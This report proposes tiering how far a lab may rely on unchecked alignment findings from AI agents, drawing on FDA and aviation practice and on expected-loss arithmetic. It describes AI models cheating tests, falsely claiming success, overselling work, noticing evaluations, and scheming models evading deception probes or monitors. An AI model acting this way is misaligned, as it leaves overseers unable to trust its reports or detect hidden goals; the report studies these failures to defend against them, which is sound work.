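# Relying on unvalidated AI-generated alignment findings in tiers set by what is at stake

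## Why AI-generated alignment findings go unchecked

Alignment research is the branch of AI safety that studies how to make AI systems do what people intend, and how to tell whether they do. Until recently people did nearly all of it. AI agents (language models that can run code, search the web and work for hours without help) now do parts of it on their own, and they produce findings faster than anyone can check them. A finding here means a claim, such as "this training method reduces deception", together with the evidence for it. One approach is to limit how a laboratory may use an unchecked finding according to the stakes, meaning the loss if someone relies on the finding and it is false. The laboratory may use it to help choose the next experiment, but not to support a decision to release a model, build a bigger one or call one safe.

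### What alignment research measures

Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* gives the usual definition of the alignment problem, which is getting an AI system to do what its user wants. Alignment in this sense concerns a model's motives, so an aligned model may still lack the ability to succeed, and a model that faithfully runs a phishing campaign for a scammer is aligned with the scammer.

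A laboratory ultimately needs the research to produce a judgement about a particular model. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), written by four researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, calls this an overall safety assessment. The assessment estimates how likely it is that the next model is not scheming, where scheming means covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. It can take the form of a safety case, which is a structured argument with evidence that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

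Nobody can measure alignment directly, because a developer can't put a powerful model in a position to do serious damage and see what happens. Researchers instead use alignment proxies, which are measurable stand-ins for alignment. Some are benchmarks, such as MASK for deception or HarmBench for jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into helping with something harmful). Others are experiments on "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave, or probes that read a model's internal activity.

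Any proxy differs from what it stands for, so people can draw a wrong conclusion even from an accurate score. Someone has to judge how large the difference is. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), Jan Leike, who leads the Alignment Science team at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, calls automated auditing the best alignment measure his team has, but also very imperfect. One model puts the target model into a scenario, such as an imminent shutdown, and tries to draw out bad behaviour; a second model grades the transcript. One known weakness is that models sometimes notice they are being tested. Leike's team traced much of this in Claude Opus 4.5 to a single dataset and removed that dataset, after which the model noticed tests less often and also misbehaved less. His best guess is that test awareness explains only a small part of the progress his team has measured, though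 he adds that he can't speak for other companies' models. Anthropic similarly describes the results of its auditing tool, Petri, as only proxies for misalignment in the real world.

### From literature search to write-up

An automated alignment researcher is an AI agent that proposes, runs and analyses alignment experiments with little human direction. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) built such agents on Claude Opus 4.8 for *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They gave each team of agents one failure to fix in a small model, such as deception or sycophancy (agreeing with whatever the user believes).

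Four "librarian" agents first read the literature and write a shared survey. Five researcher agents then work in parallel. Each reads the survey and a leaderboard of what the others have tried, searches the web again, ranks a few candidate methods and picks one. Before training anything, it writes a mini-paper with the motivation, at least five references, the training objective, the data and the settings. The system then freezes this text so that the agent can't invent a rationale after seeing the results. Two language-model monitors check the work. One checks the code for rule-breaking, such as the use of benchmark data, and the other rejects the method if the code differs materially from the mini-paper. The agent trains the small model for about half an hour on one graphics processor, sends it to a separate evaluator for scoring, posts the result to a forum and begins again in a fresh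 session. This goes on for up to 48 hours.

Other set-ups give agents more freedom. Wen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, did not prescribe a workflow, because in early trials doing so often made their agents perform worse.

Either way, there is a lot of output to check. For each failure, the best method that Chen and colleagues report was selected from roughly 150 scored methods, and they introduced the mini-papers because a person could never inspect that many by rerunning them. An agent cost them about $4 an hour in model fees, compared with the $150 an hour they paid human researchers.

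### What counts as a check

Validation means a check that is able to show a finding false and that goes beyond the work of the agent that produced it. Until a finding has passed one, it is unvalidated. An agent that rereads its own results and declares itself satisfied has not validated anything. The main forms are:

- Replication, where someone repeats the experiment, perhaps under changed conditions. Chen and colleagues applied their agents' best methods to models up to 4.7 times larger, and the gains held.
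- A prediction tested on new data. Wen and colleagues took two methods that had worked on chat data and tried them on mathematics and coding problems, where one of the two failed on code.
- Formal proof. If the finding is a theorem, for instance that a certain debate procedure rewards honest answers under stated assumptions, a mathematician or a proof-checking program can follow every step.
- Expert examination of the method. A specialist might read the training data and notice that it imitates the benchmark that scores the method, a trick that some of Chen and colleagues' agents did try.

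A check validates only claims that it could have refuted. Suppose a method lowers deception on a benchmark that the agents never saw. That is decent evidence that the method generalises to other tests of deception in similar models, but much weaker evidence that a far more capable model, trained the same way, would be honest when it could gain by lying. The monitors in the experiment above check even less. They test whether the agent kept to the rules and described its method truthfully, and a useless method can pass both checks.

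### Crisp tasks and fuzzy tasks

Some research tasks are much easier to check than others. Bowkis and colleagues, using a distinction from an earlier essay by Leike, place tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. For a crisp task, such as proving a mathematical result or writing the code for an experiment, the criteria are clear, people can verify success, and experts reliably agree on the right answer. For a fuzzy task, such as deciding what a paper implies, a good answer is harder to define, and reasonable experts may disagree.

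Fuzzy tasks can still be easy to check. It is hard to say exactly why a photograph contains a bus, but anyone can tell whether it does. The worrying tasks are the ones Bowkis and colleagues call hard to supervise, where human judgement is systematically wrong, so asking more people doesn't help. Their historical example is the luminiferous aether, a supposed medium for light that nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted without supporting evidence. In alignment, these tasks include judging how far a result on a proxy carries over to the behaviour people care about, and combining many results into an overall safety assessment.

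Work that produces a precise number also depends on judgement calls that aren't visible in the number. An agent that tests a model for bad behaviour must choose which behaviours to look for, how to build the scenario, how to interpret an ambiguous transcript and what to put in the write-up.

Wen and colleagues picked a problem with a numerical measure of success and remark that most of today's alignment research lacks one. Leike concedes that Anthropic made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks in 2025, despite aiming much of its oversight research at them, but he doubts that automation has to wait for that progress. Researchers have already made several areas measurable, and elsewhere they could write a scoring rubric, let agents optimise against it and refine it until it was hard to game. This would probably work for a good deal of research, but someone would still have to make the fuzzy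 judgement of whether the rubric measures the right thing. Wen and colleagues also say that the bottleneck is shifting towards the design of evaluations.

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith (2025) divides alignment research by how people can evaluate it. He thinks much of it resembles ordinary empirical science. The results need interpretation, but competing interpretations lead to different predictions, which researchers can test with further experiments at computer speed. He is fairly optimistic about automating this work. He worries more about conceptual research, which people can evaluate in time only by thinking and arguing, and their record at this is poor. A safety case is at least partly conceptual, since someone has to combine the experimental evidence into an estimate of risk.

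### Judging the output and judging the process

Carlsmith also distinguishes output-focused from process-focused evaluation. For a new textbook on string theory, output-focused evaluation means reading the book and trying to work out whether its claims are right. Process-focused evaluation means asking who wrote it, what their reputation is and whether anyone reviewed it.

Most real judgements mix the two, often without anyone noticing. Carlsmith imagines a detective who believes Bob's alibi because the story is detailed and consistent. The detective finds it persuasive only because he assumes Bob couldn't have made up something so elaborate. If Bob were a superintelligence, the same story would prove very little. Similarly, a manager's code review may catch innocent bugs and miss ones an employee has deliberately hidden, which is tolerable as long as the manager has good reason to think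 the employee isn't hiding any.

A reviewer usually knows that a human colleague is trying to get the right answer, but has much less reason to assume this of an AI agent, so an equally careful reading of a paper gives less assurance when an AI wrote it. The little evidence there is about how AI agents carry out their work isn't encouraging either. *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (Redwood Research, 2026) reports that current models oversell their work, play down problems and claim to have finished when they haven't, mostly on larger and harder tasks. This is the impression of one user, Ryan Greenblatt, though he is experienced and well placed to judge.

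Researchers may be able to get better evidence about the process. Carlsmith suggests training a model on problems of difficulty one, then testing whether it still behaves well at difficulty two, where people can still check. Researchers would use the result to estimate how the model will behave at difficulty three, where people can't check. Tools that reveal what a model is trying to do would also help. But a scheming model could corrupt the behavioural evidence, and perhaps some of the internal evidence too.

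### Why one finding can hide an error

Sabotage is the obvious fear, but the argument of Bowkis and colleagues doesn't need it. They assume agents that are not scheming and still expect errors to get past reviewers, for four reasons that apply to a single piece of research. (They have a further argument, about errors that many pieces of research share.)

Developers optimise models for approval by training them on human feedback, which rewards research that looks right to human judges. Suppose reviewers reliably catch arithmetic slips but rarely notice that the test cases are unrepresentative. Training will remove the slips and leave the unrepresentative test cases. Even if the total number of errors falls, those that remain are concentrated among the kinds reviewers are worst at noticing.

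Agents also make mistakes that people don't make. An agent might reveal to a model that it is being tested by naming a file scheming_test.py, which a human researcher is unlikely to do. This mistake is easy to fix once somebody has seen it, but reviewers look for the errors they know from their own work, and a model might pick up on clues too subtle for a person to think of checking.

Findings can also go unchecked because people can't follow the arguments for them. A method for aligning systems much more capable than humans may rely on unfamiliar concepts, or on patterns that an agent has picked up from more data than anyone could read. This is mostly a worry about the future, although Wen and colleagues already describe some of their agents' ideas as "alien".

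The last reason is volume. More research means more errors in total, and it pressures reviewers to read fast, so they are more likely to miss each error.

Bowkis and colleagues predict that AI errors will be harder to spot than human ones, based on plausible mechanisms rather than a measured comparison. They cite developers' own reports that, on coding tasks that are impossible to complete, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of samples. These figures show that models produce misleading work under pressure, but they don't measure the error rate of ordinary research. Bowkis and colleagues also grant that many such errors are relatively easy to catch at present.

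### Whether iteration would catch the errors

Human researchers often make mistakes, and whole fields have held false beliefs for decades, but later experiments have usually corrected these errors. On this view, an unvalidated finding from an agent is nothing new. It is a draft that follow-up work will confirm or refute. Leike told 80,000 Hours in 2023 that for many tasks, including alignment research, evaluating work is easier than producing it. He now adds that people can still read and understand what a roughly human-level automated researcher does, and that they could have agents replicate the most interesting results many times.

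Bowkis and colleagues accept the history but reply that iteration corrects errors well where hypotheses are easy to test, as in physics, and less well in fields like psychology. Alignment has an additional difficulty, because people may discover that a safety assessment was overoptimistic only by deploying a misaligned model.

Griffin (2026), in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, sets out the trade-off behind this reply. Feedback can be direct or it can be safe, and often it can't be both. Giving a drug to a patient is a direct test, but if the drug fails the patient is already dead. A petri dish is safe and may not track what happens in a body. Research on making models more capable has comfortable options in between, because a developer can try a change and watch the benchmarks or the profits. Alignment may have none, since nobody can release a misaligned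 superintelligence, observe the catastrophe and then retrain it. Griffin leaves open whether researchers could find alignment tasks with feedback that is both fairly safe and fairly direct, and treats this as a crux for the whole project. (Griffin also contributed to the paper by Bowkis and colleagues, so the two texts are closer to one argument than to two independent ones.)

The reply that iteration will correct false findings doesn't apply equally to all of them, because much depends on how people use a finding before the error is discovered. If a training trick for a small model doesn't work, someone loses an afternoon of computing time, and the next experiment will probably reveal the error. If a safety case relies on the same trick, there may be no chance to run another experiment.

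This leaves a laboratory with a few options. It can discard unvalidated findings, and lose most of what the agents produce at a time when human researchers are scarce. It can hold every finding back until someone checks it, but the queue will then grow faster than reviewers can clear it. It can trust the findings, and risk the confident mistake that Bowkis and colleagues describe. Or it can let unvalidated findings guide exploration and require more validation as the stakes rise. No laboratory appears to have published a complete scheme of this last kind, and anyone writing one would have to decide which uses belong together and what check each requires.

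## How a tier scheme matches findings to uses

A tier scheme is used only to decide whether a team may rely on a given finding for a given purpose. Relying on a finding means letting it change what one does, whether or not one believes it. A reliance tier is a group of uses that share a minimum standard of validation.

The scheme assigns tiers to uses rather than to findings, because the same finding can be good enough for choosing tomorrow's experiment but far too weak to justify releasing a model. Labeling each finding "trusted" or "untrusted" would be simpler, but it would miss this difference.

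### Five inputs and three answers

Before deciding, a reviewer needs to write down five things:

1. **The finding.** This is the claim and its evidence, stated narrowly enough that it could turn out false. "Probes detect deception" is too vague to check.
2. **The validation it has passed.** The reviewer also notes which claim each check could have refuted.
3. **The proposed use.** What will someone do differently because of the finding?
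4. **The stakes.** Suppose the finding is false and nobody notices for a while. What does the laboratory, or anyone else, lose, and can they get it back?
5. **The weight on the finding.** If the reviewer took the finding away, would the decision change?

The stakes of a use determine its tier, and the tier sets the minimum validation a finding needs. How heavily a decision relies on the finding can only raise that minimum. If a decision rests almost entirely on one finding, that finding has to meet the standard of the next tier up. The top tier has no higher standard to apply, so no decision in that tier may rest on a single finding alone.

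The reviewer then gives one of three answers. If the finding has passed the required checks, the reviewer permits the use. If it hasn't, but somebody can name a check that could show it false for this use, the reviewer demands that check. The check must be specific, such as "run the probe on 500 answers from a model that another team trained to lie", rather than "more evidence". If the finding has failed a check, or nobody can think of one that would test the claim, the reviewer refuses. A refusal covers only the proposed use, so the team can propose a more modest one.

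### Four tiers

No AI developer appears to have published such a scheme, so the table below is this report's own. Developers' published rules for releasing models mostly depend on what a model can do and don't grade the research behind the judgement.

| Tier | Typical use | Loss if the finding is false | Minimum validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Choosing what to explore | Picking the next experiment | Some wasted time and computing | None |
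| 2. Building further research | Using the finding as a premise or tool in another study | Later results inherit the error | None in advance if the new study would itself expose the error; otherwise one independent replication |
| 3. Changing training or measurement | Altering the training of a model that people will use, or replacing a benchmark | A worse model, or misleading measurements from then on | Independent replication, and a successful prediction on new data from the model concerned |
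| 4. Deciding on deployment, scaling or a safety case | Citing the finding as a reason to release a model | Possibly severe and impossible to undo | Everything in tier 3, plus expert examination of the method and of the step from the proxy to the safety claim |

The stakes decide the tier, so the typical uses are only a guide. An experiment that gives an agent access to outside computer systems belongs in a higher tier, even if the team calls it exploratory. The exact boundaries between tiers depend on how likely a finding is to be false and how large the loss would be if it were.

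The line between research and training follows *Three types of automated alignment work* (Cotton-Barratt, 2026), which distinguishes empirical research, which is science, from direct work on making a particular system more aligned, which is engineering. Cotton-Barratt adds that these categories blur, since a technique for aligning a real system can also be the subject of an experiment. In the table, trying a technique on a small test model counts as research, and applying it to a model that people will use counts as a change to training.

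Measurement is harder to place. Cotton-Barratt groups benchmark design with conceptual research, but the table puts it with training because a wrong benchmark gives misleading results to everyone who uses it afterwards, including people who never heard of the finding that led to the change.

Exploration carries some risk too. Bowkis and colleagues count steering a body of research among the tasks that people supervise badly, because it requires judging whether each direction is worth pursuing and whether the research as a whole is broad enough. One bad tip wastes a day, but several hundred with the same bias could leave a whole direction unexplored. The rule about weight gives some protection. If one agent's finding is the only reason for abandoning a line of research, a reviewer should hold it to the tier 2 standard.

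### One finding, five uses

In this invented example, an agent reports that a probe on a model's internal activations detects deceptive answers. Activations are the numbers a model computes on the way to its output, and a probe is a small classifier that reads them. The agent told an 8-billion-parameter model to answer some questions honestly and lie on others, then trained the probe to tell the two sets of activations apart. On questions held out from training, the probe flagged 94% of the lies and 3% of the honest answers.

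The finding is unvalidated, even though the probe was tested on held-back questions, because the agent that built the probe also wrote those questions and nobody else has checked the work yet.

A researcher wants to try the same kind of probe on a larger model, and the reviewer gives permission. If the original result was a fluke, the new experiment will probably fail, and the researcher will have lost a day.

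A second agent wants to use the probe to label 20,000 answers to find out which training documents make a model lie more. The probe might have learned to recognise the instruction to lie rather than lying itself. It would then miss every lie the model told without being told to. If a person labels 300 of the answers by hand, the study would expose this problem, so the reviewer can approve the use. Without that sample, the reviewer requires a replication by another team, using its own questions and a model that lies without any instruction.

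The training team then proposes to penalise the company's main model whenever the probe flags an answer. This use needs both the replication and a test on the main model. The training could also make the finding false. The agent showed that the probe detects lies in a model that nobody had trained against it. Under a penalty, a model might stop lying, or it might keep lying with activations that the probe doesn't recognise, and the probe's readings would look equally good in both cases. So the reviewer adds another check, which is to train a small model against the probe and then count its lies without using the probe, for example by asking questions whose answers the model has already shown it knows.

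Next, someone drafting a safety case wants to write that the probe flagged nothing in a million conversations, so the model isn't scheming. The reviewer refuses because the evidence concerns lies that a small model told on request. The safety case needs a claim about lies that a much more capable model chooses to tell while trying to avoid detection, and nobody has known examples of those on which to test the probe. Researchers could train models to imitate such behaviour, but then someone would have to judge how good the imitation was.

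Suppose the probe flags 40 answers in the last week of testing, and someone proposes delaying the release by two days to read them. If the probe is wrong, the company loses two days. Because the delay rests entirely on the probe, the standard rises from tier 1 to tier 2. The finding still meets that standard because reading the answers would expose a false alarm. The reviewer can therefore approve the delay based on the probe, even though the probe could not be used to justify the release.

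### Pursuing an idea and accepting it

Philosophers of science have long distinguished accepting a theory, which means treating it as if it were true, from pursuing it, which means spending effort developing it. Larry Laudan called these the contexts of acceptance and pursuit in *Progress and Its Problems* (1977). He thought it could be rational to pursue a newer theory even when a rival had the better overall record, as long as the newer theory was solving problems at a faster rate. If scientists worked only on the theory with the best record, they would rarely develop a new one far enough to compete.

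A tier scheme can borrow the distinction but not Laudan's test, because he was writing about theories and research traditions, which build up a record over years. A finding that an agent has just posted has no such record, so the case for pursuing it has to rest mostly on how little would be lost if it is wrong.

L. Jonathan Cohen made a different distinction in *An Essay on Belief and Acceptance* (1992). He defined belief as an involuntary disposition to feel that something is true, and acceptance as a voluntary policy of using a claim as a premise in a particular context. A defence lawyer can accept her client's innocence in court while privately doubting it.

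Reliance is close to what Cohen calls acceptance. A researcher who is 90% sure that the probe works may still not cite it in a safety case, and a colleague who thinks it is probably junk may still run the next experiment on it. The rule is therefore enforceable in principle, because a laboratory can control which premises go into a document but not what its staff believe. Its weakness is that beliefs influence people anyway. Someone convinced that the probe works may read an ambiguous transcript more generously without mentioning the probe.

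Laudan's and Cohen's distinctions don't match exactly. The agent that labels 20,000 answers with the probe is pursuing the finding in Laudan's sense, but it also accepts the finding in Cohen's sense, because it uses the finding as a premise. The table therefore attaches a condition to further research but none to exploration.

### How the FDA grades AI models in drug decisions

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether companies may sell a medicine, and some of the evidence it receives now comes from AI models. FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) proposes seven steps for establishing whether such a model is credible. The company first states the question the model will help answer. It then describes the "context of use", meaning the model's exact role and whether other evidence will be used alongside it.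 Next, it rates the risk, plans how to test the model, carries out the plan, documents the results and decides whether the model is adequate for that role.

The risk rating combines two judgements, model influence and decision consequence. Model influence is how much the model's evidence contributes relative to the other evidence. Decision consequence is the significance of a bad outcome from a wrong decision, and FDA recommends considering both its severity and its probability. The company has to rate the consequence without regard to how it uses the model. It then combines the two ratings using a matrix rather than a formula, and risk rises with either rating.

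FDA works through two hypothetical cases. Drug A can cause a life-threatening reaction, so in earlier trials every participant stayed under observation for 24 hours after a dose. The company now wants to use an AI model to predict, from lab results and other baseline data, who is at low risk and can go home. The model alone would decide, so its influence is high. The consequence of a wrong prediction is also high, because someone could have the reaction away from proper treatment. The overall risk is therefore high.

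Drug B comes in vials, and an AI system inspects images of every vial to check whether it contains the right volume. A wrong volume could lead to medication errors, so the consequence is again high. But the manufacturer also measures the volume in a representative sample from each batch, so the AI system's influence is low and the overall risk is medium.

The amount of evidence FDA asks for then depends on the model's risk. FDA may ask for minimal information about the design and data of some low-risk models, but for a high-risk model it may ask for full information about both, and more. It also expects a high-risk model to meet stricter performance criteria.

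FDA took the main concepts from V&V 40, an American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) standard for physics-based computer models of medical devices. That standard too begins with a question, a context of use and an assessment of model risk. The guidance doesn't cover drug discovery, which is much like the exploration tier. A company that uses AI to look for promising molecules doesn't need to follow the seven steps, presumably because laboratory tests and clinical trials will check the molecules later.

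The guidance isn't binding and still seems to be a draft. Drug Discovery News' *FDA's Action Plan for AI in Drug Development* lists it as pending finalization, and no final version appears to have come out since. Bilodeau (2026), in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*, reports that the agency's plans are less certain because the commissioner and the chief AI officer have left, although the acting commissioner calls AI a top priority.

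The general approach also appears in other documents. According to Jones Day's *EMA And FDA Align On Good AI Practice In Drug Development* (2026), the FDA and its European counterpart jointly published voluntary principles in January 2026 that include a risk-based approach and a clear context of use. Mintz's *FDA In Flux* (2026) describes an FDA discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. The paper also rates risk on two scales, one for how independently the device acts and one for what happens if someone relies on a wrong output.

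FDA has gone further with alternatives to animal testing, such as chips that carry living human cells. National Law Review's *Beyond Animal Testing* (2026) describes a March 2026 draft guidance under which a method without formal validation may help answer a specific question about toxicity, as part of a larger body of evidence. FDA also warns that using a method in one past review doesn't make it generally approved. Both points fit the idea that permission should cover a specific use of a method.

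The comparison with alignment is weakest on evidence. A company can count its model's errors because doctors can see whether a patient had the reaction and a technician can measure the liquid in a vial. Nobody can count the errors of a probe meant to detect scheming in a powerful model, because developers have only proxies to compare it with.

Low influence is also harder to establish for alignment findings. In the vial example, the sample measurements don't depend on the camera. But a second test for deception might fail for the same reason as the first, in which case the two together would give much less protection than they seem to. This is why weight can only raise the standard in the scheme above, whereas FDA lets low influence reduce the overall risk.

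Medicine can also rely more on finding faults later. Mintz reports that FDA officials are considering whether to accept more uncertainty before approving a generative AI device in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. A laboratory could do the same for faults that show up in use and that it can repair, but this would be unwise for a model that might be hiding its behaviour. A drug company also submits its evidence to an outside agency, while a laboratory that adopted a tier scheme on its own would be judging its own work.

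### How aviation grades software tools

Aviation engineers focus more on whether anyone checks a tool's output. They use software tools to write, compile and test an aircraft's software. DO-330 (ED-215 in Europe), a 2011 standard from the American standards body RTCA, sets out how to qualify such a tool, which means showing that engineers can rely on it in a particular project. The standard remains in use, and *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* (2017), from the European Union's aviation regulator, EASA, accepts it as one way, but not the only way, to meet the rules.

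A tool needs qualification when engineers use it to eliminate, reduce or automate a required process and nobody verifies the output. The Forum for Aeronautical Software's *Tool Qualification Impacts* (2020), an informational paper with no official force, gives the compiler as an example of a tool that doesn't need it. A compiler turns source code into the program that runs on the aircraft, so a bug in it could be dangerous, but engineers test the finished software, and those tests also check the compiler's work. A tool that generates source code from diagrams needs the strictest qualification if it writes the most safety-critical software and nobody compares the code with the diagrams.

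Where a tool does need qualification, the required level depends on how critical the aircraft software is, from A (the most critical) to D, and on what sort of error the tool could cause. There are five tool qualification levels (TQLs), of which TQL-1 is the strictest:

| What the tool could do | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert an error into the aircraft's software | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
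| Miss an error, when engineers have cut back other processes because of the tool | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Miss an error, with no such cutback | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

TQL-1 requires much more effort than TQL-5. Forum for Aeronautical Software lists 76 objectives for TQL-1 and 14 for TQL-5, the level that applies to most tools. At TQL-5, engineers can treat the tool as a black box and need no evidence about how its makers developed it.

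Forum for Aeronautical Software explains that the qualification requirement also applies to the tools used to build or verify a tool at any of the four stricter levels, unless someone verifies their output. The equivalent in alignment would be to ask what checked the probe and what checked the agent that replicated it, which is only possible if the laboratory records what each finding depends on.

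Tier 2 in the scheme above uses the compiler rule, which is only as reliable as the later check. For aircraft software, engineers do that check by testing against written requirements. Nobody has written such requirements for "does not deceive", so the later check in alignment may be another proxy.

Tools also change less often than AI agents. When a qualified tool or its working environment changes, EASA expects engineers to analyse the effects. An AI agent may produce a new kind of argument in every session, and a laboratory may replace the underlying model within months. An agent's good record in one area of research is therefore weaker evidence about its next finding than years of use are about a compiler's next output. Unlike compilers, AI agents are also trained on human approval, which Bowkis and colleagues argue favours the mistakes that reviewers miss.

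Copying the table of levels would also be a mistake because it would hold deception probes to too lenient a standard. Even for the most critical software, aviation treats a tool that can only miss errors more leniently than one that can insert them. This is reasonable when engineers have built the software to strict standards, because the tool is looking for faults they have already worked to prevent. A deception probe can also only miss things, so by analogy it would get one of the lighter levels. But developers have no comparably reliable way of building a model that doesn't deceive people. If a safety case relied on the probe, the probe could be the main reason for thinking the model honest, and a missed lie would matter at least as much as an inserted error does on an aircraft.

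## Where the boundaries should fall

A laboratory can work out where one tier should end and the next begin by comparing expected losses. An expected loss is a loss multiplied by the chance of suffering it, so a 30% chance of losing ten days counts as three days. The comparison needs four quantities:

- *p*, the chance that the finding is false
- *L*, the loss if a team relies on the finding and it is false
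- *G*, the gain if a team relies on the finding and it is true
- *c*, the cost of a check, including the delay

A team that ignores the finding gains and loses nothing. Relying on it without a check has an expected value of (1 − *p*)*G* − *pL*, which is positive when *p* is below *G*/(*G* + *L*). If a perfect check exists, using it has an expected value of (1 − *p*)*G* − *c*, because the team incurs *c* for the check whatever the result and relies only on a true finding.

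A perfect check is the best option when *c* is less than both *pL* and (1 − *p*)*G*. If *c* is more than *pL*, the check would prevent too little expected loss to be worth doing. If *c* is more than (1 − *p*)*G*, the finding's expected benefit is too small to justify checking it.

### One finding and three losses

Suppose an agent reports that removing certain documents from the training data makes a model less deceptive. The finding has a 30% chance of being false, and checking it takes five researcher-days. These numbers and those in the table are invented. The last two columns show the team's expected gain in researcher-days.

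| Use | *G* | *L* | Expected loss *pL* | Rely unchecked | Check first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing tomorrow's experiment | 3 | 2 | 0.6 | 1.5 | −2.9 |
| Premise of a longer study | 60 | 100 | 30 | 12 | 37 |
| Reason to release a model | 100 | 100,000 | 30,000 | −29,930 | 65 |

Only the first use should go unchecked. For the longer study, relying on the finding is better than ignoring it, but checking it first is better still. For the release, relying on it unchecked would be a terrible bet. (A loss of 100,000 researcher-days is about 450 years of one person's work, and the harm from a dangerous model could be far greater than that.)

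With these numbers, a check is worth doing when the loss exceeds *c*/*p*, or about 17 researcher-days. If the check took one day instead of five, the boundary would drop to about three days. Automated replication that takes little researcher time is therefore a reason to check more findings, as long as it could expose the error.

### Checks that miss errors

Real checks make mistakes, so suppose this one misses 10% of false findings and rejects 5% of true ones. If 300 of 1,000 findings are false, the check passes 30 of them and 665 of the 700 true ones, so 30 of the 695 that pass, or 4.3%, are false. A second check leaves 3 false findings and about 632 true ones, and a third leaves 0.3 and about 600.

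This assumes the checks are independent, meaning that a false finding that passes one check is no more likely than other false findings to pass the next. Two replications that use the same faulty benchmark aren't independent.

The team also needs a tolerance, the highest chance of error at which relying on the finding still beats ignoring it. For the release, the tolerance is 100/(100 + 100,000), or about 0.1%, so the finding has to pass three checks. The next table shows the largest loss for which each number of checks is enough, with the gain fixed at 100 researcher-days.

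| Checks passed | Chance the finding is false | Largest loss at which relying beats ignoring |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | about 230 days |
| 1 | 4.3% | about 2,200 days |
| 2 | 0.5% | about 21,000 days |
| 3 | 0.05% | about 200,000 days |

Each check multiplies the loss the team can tolerate by more than nine, so a laboratory needs only a few more checks when the stakes are a thousand times higher.

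Three checks are the minimum for the release, but a fourth would still be worth doing. After three, the expected loss is about 50 days. A fourth check removes about 45 of them, but it takes five days of work and has a 5% chance of rejecting a true finding worth 100 days. A fifth would take about as much work and carry about the same risk, but save less than five days. The rejections also add up, and about 14% of true findings fail at least one of the first three checks.

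Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies similar reasoning to red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do something harmful. Suppose releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the model is as likely to be unsafe as safe before testing. To justify release, a clean test has to cut the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of 100. If an unsafe model does harm on 1% of prompts and a safe one does harm half as often, that takes 915 prompts with no failures. If the unsafe rate is 0.01% and the safe rate is again half that, it takes 92,097.

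The number of prompts a test needs depends much more on how rare the harm is than on the stakes. Cutting the odds by a factor of 100 takes only twice as many prompts as cutting them by a factor of 10, but a harm that is ten times rarer takes ten times as many. Kaur takes 100,000 prompts as the feasible maximum. If a harm occurs less than about 1.4 times in 100,000 prompts, a clean result on all 100,000 wouldn't halve the odds. Kaur's harm rates are assumptions, but the arithmetic is simple and the problem is real. A longer run of the same test may be infeasible, in which case a reviewer should ask for another kind of evidence or refuse the use.

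### Losses that nobody can undo

The comparison so far assumes that the team has to decide now, but often it can wait. Suppose a finding has a 30% chance of being false, and relying on it gains the team 100 days if it is true and loses 100 if it is false. Relying on it now has an expected value of 40 days. But if the team will learn within a month whether the finding is true, and waiting that long loses 10 days, then waiting has an expected value of 60 days.

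Now suppose the team can reverse its decision after a month, having lost only 5 days. Relying on the finding at once is then worth 68.5 days. Waiting is a mistake in this case because the team can undo the loss, even though the chance of error is the same as before.

*Metis AI* (2026) summarises two classic works on irreversible decisions. Arrow and Fisher (1974) showed that when the results of such a decision are uncertain, keeping the ability to act differently as new information arrives has a "quasi-option value". Dixit and Pindyck (1994) compared an irreversible commitment to using up a financial option. Committing removes the ability to choose later, so the gains must outweigh the losses by enough to make up for that.

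Waiting helps only if someone learns something in the meantime. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) distinguishes learning by waiting, where people find out more about a technology just as time passes, from learning by doing, where they have to scale it up to find out what it does. In the paper's model, scaling up can't be reversed, so learning by doing risks locking in harm, while learning by waiting delays the benefits. The paper concludes that a regulator should cap how far a firm can scale up in each period and adjust the cap as evidence comes in.

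Their subject is the regulation of firms, but a laboratory could also release a model in steps, so that each step puts less at stake. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) makes a similar case for companies that adopt AI. A limited pilot costs less than full deployment, and the company can learn from it before making the main decision. According to earlier research cited in the paper, staging a decision has this advantage only if the possible loss is bounded and a real decision remains to be made later.

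A fault such as flattery, which shows up in a small release, meets both conditions, but a model that hides its behaviour may meet neither. Leaving such a model on a server for six months wouldn't help much unless researchers used the time to develop better tests.

### Warnings and reassurances

The deception probe in the earlier example could justify delaying a release but not going ahead with one. The formula shows why this holds for unvalidated warnings and reassurances in general. Suppose an agent reports that a model due for release hides its reasoning from the system that monitors it. Delaying the release loses the laboratory 100 researcher-days if the warning is false and avoids a loss of 100,000 if it is true, so delaying is the better choice as long as the chance of a false alarm is below 99.9%. Releasing the model because of a reassurance would risk losing 100,000 researcher-days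 to save 100, so the chance of error would have to be below 0.1%.

If the laboratory applied this rule literally, it would never release anything, because agents can write hundreds of warnings and each would lead to a 100-day delay. The laboratory also can't count the benefit of avoiding the same catastrophe again for each warning. A warning should therefore usually lead to a short pause and a check, and to a long delay only if the check confirms it. If 99% of warnings are false alarms, a five-day check on each avoids nearly all of the unnecessary delay.

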